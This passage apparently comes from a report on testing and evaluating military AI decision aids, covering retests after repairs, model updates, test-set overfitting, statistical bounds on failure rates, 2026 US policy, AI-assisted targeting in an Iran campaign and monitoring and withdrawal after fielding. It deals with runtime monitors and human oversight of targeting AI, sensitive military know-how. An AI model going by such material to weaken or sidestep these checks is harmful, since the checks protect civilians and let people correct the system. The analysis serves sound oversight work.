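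The rule is the best of the four here, but the count of bad plans doesn't show how many good plans it blocks. If it blocks 20 good plans to stop 28 bad ones, some targets will escape. The engineers could reduce the number that escape by making the rule rank doubtful plans lower and show the reason, instead of deleting them.

The rule also needs testing. It is a simple form of runtime assurance because it overrides the AI, and the Department of Defense cautions that runtime assurance can make a system more robust but also adds new ways to fail. Testers have to verify that the monitor detects bad cases, that it hands over in time and that the fallback can do the job. In the cloud case, the fallback is the next plan on the list, which might depend on a tanker aircraft that another mission is already using.

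A sensible design would combine the weather rule with a warning that appears only when the weather report is missing or old, since the rule cannot cover those cases. Operators would see few warnings, and nearly all of them would matter.

### When the division of tasks is at fault

The operator spent 12 seconds on the plan, but the weather check alone takes 15. A warning or a training course would not give her more time, and she would still have to check the weapon against the weather report herself, which the software could do almost instantly for every plan.

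The experiments on warnings described earlier were not encouraging, and the Army's experience with training Patriot crews was worse. After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in later tests. Warnings and training are still tempting because they are quick to add and require no software changes. They also make the next failure look like the operator's fault, since the program can show that it warned her about cloud.

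The guidebook calls for dividing tasks in a way that does not overtax people. It treats redesign as necessary if users with the expected knowledge and training cannot work with the model, even if the model performs as intended. When a person has to monitor the AI, the monitoring must remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. A weather check that works at the start of a shift but fails in the tenth hour does not meet that standard.

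Training is still the right fix for a gap in knowledge. If operators had plenty of time but did not know that cloud blocks the sensor, they would need to learn it. Some checks depend on information that the software lacks, such as a commander's spoken order to spare a bridge. The program should assign those checks to a person and take another task away from that person.

A bad division of tasks is much easier to change before engineers have built the software around it. Developers in DASH 2 watched crews work unaided before designing their tools. Henley presents this as part of a repeated cycle of design and testing. Testing a paper mock-up with typical users for an afternoon could show that nobody has time to open the weather page. Fixing that problem after fielding might require new software, another security approval and retraining. A two-hour course for 200 operators would alone take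 400 hours of their time.

The Department of Defense gives another reason why late repairs cost more. Each test takes more preparation and manual work as a model moves from digital simulation into real hardware. If testers then trace a problem to the model, engineers may have to repeat data preparation, training and assessment while others on the program are trying to move on.

### Retesting the repair

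The engineers add the weather rule, and the testers retest the aid in four steps:

1. They run the original problem again.
2. They vary it, with thinner cloud, cloud that will clear in ten minutes, an old weather report and no report.
3. They rerun clear-sky problems that the aid used to solve, to see whether it still can.
4. They run full missions with new operators, and cut the weather feed in some of them.

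The fourth step matters because the repair may change how people behave. Operators who learn that the aid checks the weather may stop checking it themselves. If the weather feed then fails, they may accept more bad plans than they did before the repair.

A design change that improves one aspect of a system can make another worse. In a hypothetical example from the Department of Defense, developers of a chemical-attack detector heavily penalise missed attacks during training. The detector will then tend to give more false alarms, possibly so many that soldiers cannot use it. Testers who measured only missed attacks would report the change as a success.

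For this reason, a projected improvement cannot replace a retest. According to Henley, a single adjustment to one algorithm in DASH 2 "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If so, one fault caused at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations, and it would make sense to fix it first. But in her announcement, Henley does not describe the adjustment, explain how its effect was estimated or report a retest.

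Suppose the estimate came from counting the recommendations that had the fault. If 70 out of 100 recommendations are valid and 20 of the other 30 have the fault, the projection is 90 valid recommendations. In a retest, 5 of those 20 might still fail because the aircraft lacks fuel, and the adjustment might make 4 of the original 70 invalid, which would leave 81. Henley reports 97% for the best tool in DASH 3, but the tools were doing a different task, so that figure doesn't show whether the estimate was right. General Claude told The War Zone that the two-week sprint left too little time to build in "the checks and balances".

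Public examples of a test result that led to a successful change in a fielded military AI system are hard to find. Engineers on the X-62A changed an agent's behaviour after pilots complained about it, but that was an experimental aircraft. Patriot is the clearest fielded case, though its automation is older. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix the misclassifications found in operational tests, and the Army had not trained crews to deal with them before the 2003 shootdowns. The partial fix might have been safer if crews had known which aircraft the system could still misclassify.

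CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a page of self-assessment questions, asks defence organisations whether they have feedback loops that use test results to refine their systems. An organisation could easily answer yes without having repaired anything. A more revealing measure is how many failures from the last test now have a known cause, a repair and a successful retest.

### When the system changes again

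A later update can undo a repair or make old test results irrelevant. Repeating every test after every update would be too slow, so testers have to choose according to what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Accuracy in each condition, worst cases, past failures, and whether operators can predict and catch the new errors |
| New data, such as another weather feed | Checks on units, timing and gaps, then every problem that uses the data |
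| New display | Whether operators read it correctly, their workload, and how often they accept bad plans |
| New division of tasks or procedure | Full missions with the whole crew |

When a system keeps learning, the Department of Defense wants retesting to cover worst-case as well as average performance. An update could raise the share of valid plans from 90% to 93% and still introduce a rare plan that sends an aircraft through friendly fire. The guidebook also tells programs to keep test teams and equipment after fielding, which is expensive but hard to avoid if the model will keep changing.

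The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires a review before fielding to confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If engineers can rewrite the software in a day but need three months to retest it, the military will have to either wait for the fix or field it untested.

Updates also make operators' knowledge out of date, so a team can get worse even when its software improves. Suppose an old version of the planning aid gets 100 of 1,000 plans wrong, all in mountains. Operators have learned to check mountain plans and catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A new version gets only 60 wrong, but they are all on the coast, where operators trust it and catch only 12, so 48 get through.

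*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment on this problem. People first learned where an AI adviser made mistakes, then received a more accurate version. For one group the mistakes stayed in the same places, for another they changed in ways consistent with what people had learned (a compatible update), and for a third the update brought new kinds of error (an incompatible update). Compatible updates improved the team's performance, while incompatible ones hurt it even though the AI had become more accurate. Performance eventually stabilised again. The participants were not military operators, and a crew with years of experience of one version might take much longer to adjust.

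One remedy is to penalise the new model during training for mistakes that the old one did not make, although this somewhat reduces its accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried tailoring this penalty to each user, with very uneven results. One variant improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 72% for one simulated user and worsened it by 21% for another. Personalised models would also be awkward for a military crew, because two operators could get different advice on the same target and testers would have to check every version.

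An easier precaution is to run the old and new versions of the AI on the same stored problems and list those that only the new version gets wrong. Operators can then practise on these problems before they get the update. The Department of Defense similarly wants training to continue after fielding and to adapt as the AI's behaviour changes.

### Higher scores without a better system

Stored problems are useful for checking that old repairs still work, but they become a poor measure of overall quality as engineers tune the system to them. If every problem involving cloud in the test set takes place near one northern airfield, a rule against heat-seeking weapons at that airfield will give the aid a perfect score on those problems. The aid will still recommend the wrong missile under cloud in the south.

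Even if engineers never see the individual problems, scores can rise by luck when they pick the best of several versions, just as they can when a battle lab picks the best of several tools. If engineers test 20 versions on the same 100 problems, and each version has a true accuracy of 80% and makes errors independently, the best will score about 87%.

The usual protection is a separate set of problems that developers cannot use. The guidebook recommends reserving independent test sets for outside testers. For language models, Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024) make a stronger recommendation in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, a report for the Pentagon's operational test office. They expect developers to train on all public data, so they want the Pentagon to keep private test sets for each task. That is sensible, although their summary does not measure how much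 public tests inflate scores.

A private set also becomes less useful as engineers see its problems. They need to see the problem that exposed the cloud fault to repair it, and after that testers can use the problem only to check whether the fault has returned. Testers should move it to the stored set and write a new one for the private set. Several people should write the new problems, because someone who always imagines thick cloud will not discover that the weather rule fails in thin cloud.

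## Judging whether the evidence is enough to field

A program near the end of testing may have a good simulator score, a worrying red-team finding and a few live trials without problems. A commander or official then has to decide what these results justify. Often they justify fielding only with limits, because the evidence covers some users, tasks and conditions better than others.

### From test results to permitted use

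Callahan wants the military to ask whether a specific system can be shown to do its task lawfully in a specific context, rather than whether an AI can be trustworthy. That is a better question, but for a human-AI team the answer also has to cover the people. A claim about the drone-video classifier might read: "Analysts who have passed the two-day course, using version 4 in daylight with at least 30 seconds for each mark, will wrongly report fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as military."

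Testers then compare the claim with the evidence and look for gaps. The results here are invented:

| Evidence | Result | Gap | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in a simulator | Analysts accept 20% of wrong marks with 30 seconds to decide, and 55% with ten | Nobody tested tired analysts | At least 30 seconds per mark, and no double shifts |
| Six weeks of shadow running | The classifier is as accurate on live video as on stored video | It was summer | No use in snow |
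| Red team | Crews trusted marks on frozen video until engineers added a clock to the display | Other kinds of interference | Ignore the marks if the clock stops |
| Field trial | No wrong reports on 300 civilian vehicles | One type of drone | No use with other drones |

Each limit on the system's use comes from a gap in the evidence, so the program can lift the limit by filling the gap. For example, a winter of shadow running might justify use in snow.

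A limit is useful only if the crew can keep to it. Analysts can see whether it is snowing, but they can't control how fast vehicles arrive. If marks come every 15 seconds, an analyst working alone can't spend 30 seconds on each. The unit could add a second analyst, or the software could hold back the less important marks. If neither is possible, the program should judge the system on its results when analysts have ten seconds per mark.

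Pooling results from different test methods can be misleading. Suppose crews misreport none of 3,000 synthetic vehicles and four of 100 real ones. The pooled failure rate is 0.13%, but the rate on real vehicles is 4%, which is a better estimate of the rate in use. A good result from one method also can't cancel a bad one from another. If a red team can reliably make crews report a civilian bus as a tank, an enemy could do the same, however well the crews scored in the simulator.

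### How many clean trials are enough

The field trial in the table had no failures in 300 trials. By the formula used earlier for test flights, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A team with that failure rate would get through all 300 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. The result barely supports a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 trials. A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, that would take 300 days instead of 30.

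If a failure does occur, the program needs a larger test to support the same claim:

| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,800 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough, the bound no longer holds.

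Requiring a perfect record also means rejecting many good systems. A team with a true failure rate of 1 in 200, half the claimed maximum, would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A program with the budget for 773 trials could allow three failures, and would then pass the same team 46% of the time.

The 1% bound also assumes that the trials were independent, that they were representative of real use and that the system did not change. It gets much weaker if any of these is untrue:

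| How the program ran its 300 clean trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Independent, representative trials of one version | 1% |
| Engineers updated the model after 200 trials | 3% for the new version |
| 15 crews did 20 trials each, with a within-crew correlation of 0.2 | about 5% |
| Only 30 of the trials were at night | 9.5% at night |

If none of the trials took place at night, they provide no bound for night missions. The 200 trials before the update may still count as evidence if the change was small, but the program has to show that it was small by repeating the relevant tests.

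Running 3,000 realistic trials is impractical for many military systems. The program can instead make each failure less harmful, for example by letting a mark trigger a look from a second drone but never directly trigger a strike.

### US rules in December 2026

US law has long barred major weapon programs from full-rate production until they finish initial operational testing. Many AI tools fall outside this rule because they are too small to count as major programs, or are software that units can start using without a production decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a certification.

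Autonomous weapons have their own policy, directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues explain that a person could assess the area and release a weapon that then operates by itself, so the directive does not require human control of every shot. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but since the 2026 act the Pentagon has had to tell Congress within 30 days, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected length. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require another notice if the Pentagon extends a waiver, which seems sensible because a temporary waiver can easily become permanent.

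The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report, described the revision as still under way later that month. As of early December, no new version appears to be public.

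Section 1533 of the 2026 act, which covers AI more broadly, orders a team led by the head of CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool with 50 operators could therefore fall outside the compulsory assessment, although its errors might be far more dangerous than those of an office chatbot with 50,000 users. Basumallik and colleagues raise the same concern about powerful systems with few users.

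The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets a much faster timetable. It aims for frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of release, so a model released in December 2026 should be in use by January 2027, about five months before the assessment framework is due. The strategy's Barrier Removal Board can waive test requirements that come from policy, but not those set by law. The department's guidebooks on testing AI are mostly advice, so a program may not need a waiver to skip the crew tests they recommend.

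NSPM-11 mostly reinforces this approach. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and put speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). One of its four pillars is assurance, which means making sure AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum assigns no office or money to this work. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the pillars will become contract requirements. That could help testers if the contracts also give them access to the models' logs.

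Congress may change the rules again in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. A subcommittee draft from May, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend the policy on autonomous weapons to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including planning assistants and tools that develop targets. It calls for operational testing and operator training in proportion to the risk, special safeguards for systems in temporary use, and periodic reviews of systems already in service. It would also write the 30-day objective into law, but would still require programs to comply with existing test rules.

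The Senate's version is more prescriptive about autonomous weapons, but Basumallik and colleagues say it leaves the future of the directive's waiver process unclear. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). After the November elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. In early December, none of these provisions was law yet. Negotiations were in their final stage, and congressional leaders were reportedly considering combining the bill with government funding, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

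NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 has six principles for responsible use, including reliability, traceability and governability, according to Callahan. NATO also wants its members' AI systems to go through a verifiable testing process. Principles like these show what a program needs evidence about, but not how much evidence is enough or who may waive the requirement. The US rules are more specific on those questions, though they leave large gaps.

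### The argument over speed

Defense Secretary Hegseth argues that the Pentagon's procedures are too slow for modern war. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said on 30 September, when he announced a new command for autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' report on the speech, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, adds that drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. A military that spends two years testing a drone may field it after the enemy has learned to stop it. Soldiers may also die while waiting for a tool that mostly works.

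Use in the field also teaches lessons that tests miss. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon expands or cuts under Project Agincourt, the plan that leads up to the new command. The project's leaders promise not to declare systems ready on paper. Judging systems this way is attractive when everyone can see the failures, such as a drone crash. It works less well for a classifier, because a unit may never learn about a truck the classifier missed, and combat rarely provides a similar unit without the tool for comparison.

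Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. On 1 May, it increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They also say that operators work around tools they distrust, so haste can be self-defeating. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and did not test targeting, so it is weak evidence of how current models would perform in a command post, but the wide range is a good reason to test each model on the task it will actually do.

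Skipping tests does not reliably save time. The strategy's priority projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly. The subtitle of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) suggests that requiring mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible. This is about weapon programs in general, but it fits the experience of programs that find a design fault after building everything around it.

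A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a tool would help crews find two more missile launchers a month, unless it has a hidden fault that would make them miss five more a month. The program has six months. It can field the tool now and withdraw it after two months if the fault appears, or it can first run a one-month test that always finds the fault and field the tool only if it passes.

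| Chance of a hidden fault | Average gain from fielding now | Average gain from testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8 launchers | 9 launchers |
| 30% | 5.4 launchers | 7 launchers |

If the chance of a fault is 10%, fielding now is slightly better than testing for a month first, but if it is 30%, testing first is better. If crews would not notice the fault within the six months, fielding now gains only 7.8 launchers even at the lower chance, and testing first is better in both cases. Advocates of speed therefore need to show that units would notice a bad tool quickly, while advocates of testing need to show that their tests are short and find real faults, since a six-month test that misses the fault would be the worst choice.

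The calculation counts only launchers. If the same fault could also lead crews to strike civilians, the program would need much stronger evidence before taking the risk.

### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

The US used AI in targeting on a very large scale during Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

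These figures show that AI played a substantial part in producing targets and that the campaign moved fast. They do not show how many of the AI's targets were struck, how many of its suggestions were wrong or how often people caught the errors. They also do not show that people checked the targets carelessly. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel could spend almost half an hour on each target.

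Even a small error rate matters at this scale. With 1,000 targets a day, an unnoticed error rate of 1% would mean ten wrong targets a day, and a rate of 0.1% would mean one. A program with only 300 error-free trials cannot rule out the 1% rate.

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments with planted errors support their concern, since participants often approved wrong advice. But the participants were not targeting staff in the Iran campaign, so their error rates can't be carried over to it. The approval step is weak evidence of safety, so a program needs data on how many wrong targets its staff catch at the pace of a real campaign.

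Oliverio's article links to an earlier report about a deadly strike on a school in Iran that raised doubts about the Pentagon's plans for AI targeting. Those doubts are not evidence that an AI chose the school. To find out whether one did, investigators would need a log of what the AI recommended, what the staff saw and who approved the strike.

Governments disagree about whether international rules should require human checks. At UN talks in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia succeeded in removing a draft requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack, according to Adevărul. Another deleted passage required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably.

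### Monitoring after fielding and deciding to withdraw

No test covers every condition, so a fielding decision should include a plan for noticing when the system no longer performs as claimed. Callahan calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient" and wants systems retested continuously using data from operations. He works for an AI vendor that could profit from such retesting, but enemies adapt and models change, which can make earlier test results out of date.

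Monitoring after deployment is not guaranteed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was deployed. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when it is more excusable not to have settled how monitoring will work. But that stage is also the cheapest time to build in the logs that monitoring needs.

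A unit can't rely on complaints to find errors, because operators don't report errors they haven't noticed. The unit using the drone-video classifier could pick 200 reports of military vehicles at random each month and send someone to find out what each vehicle really was. As in shadow running, it should also check some of the vehicles that analysts dismissed. If analysts start accepting nearly every mark, or the drones move to a region with different vehicles, the unit should check more closely without waiting for errors to appear.

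The program should set the criteria for withdrawing a tool before fielding it, while nobody depends on it yet. Suppose the program considers 1 wrong report in 200 acceptable and 6 in 200 dangerous, and decides to suspend the tool if a month's sample of 200 contains four or more wrong reports. A tool with the acceptable error rate would be suspended in about 2% of months, and one with the dangerous rate in about 85%. A lower threshold would catch more bad tools but would also suspend good ones more often.

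Some events should not have to wait for a monthly count:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI recommends a hospital as a target | Suspend targeting use at once and investigate, even if someone caught it |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Return to the last tested version |
| The unit moves outside the tested conditions | Stop using the tool there until tests cover them |
| The log stops recording | Restrict use to tasks where an error does little harm |

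The House draft would create a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents across the department. One unit could then learn about a fault that another has already found, as long as operators can report their own mistakes without expecting punishment.

Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off without asking the office that bought it. That person will hesitate if the crew can no longer work without the tool, so crews need to keep practising the old method. A unit could run one shift a month without the AI and time it. If the work takes three times as long, the commander knows how many extra analysts the unit would need if it had to withdraw the tool.
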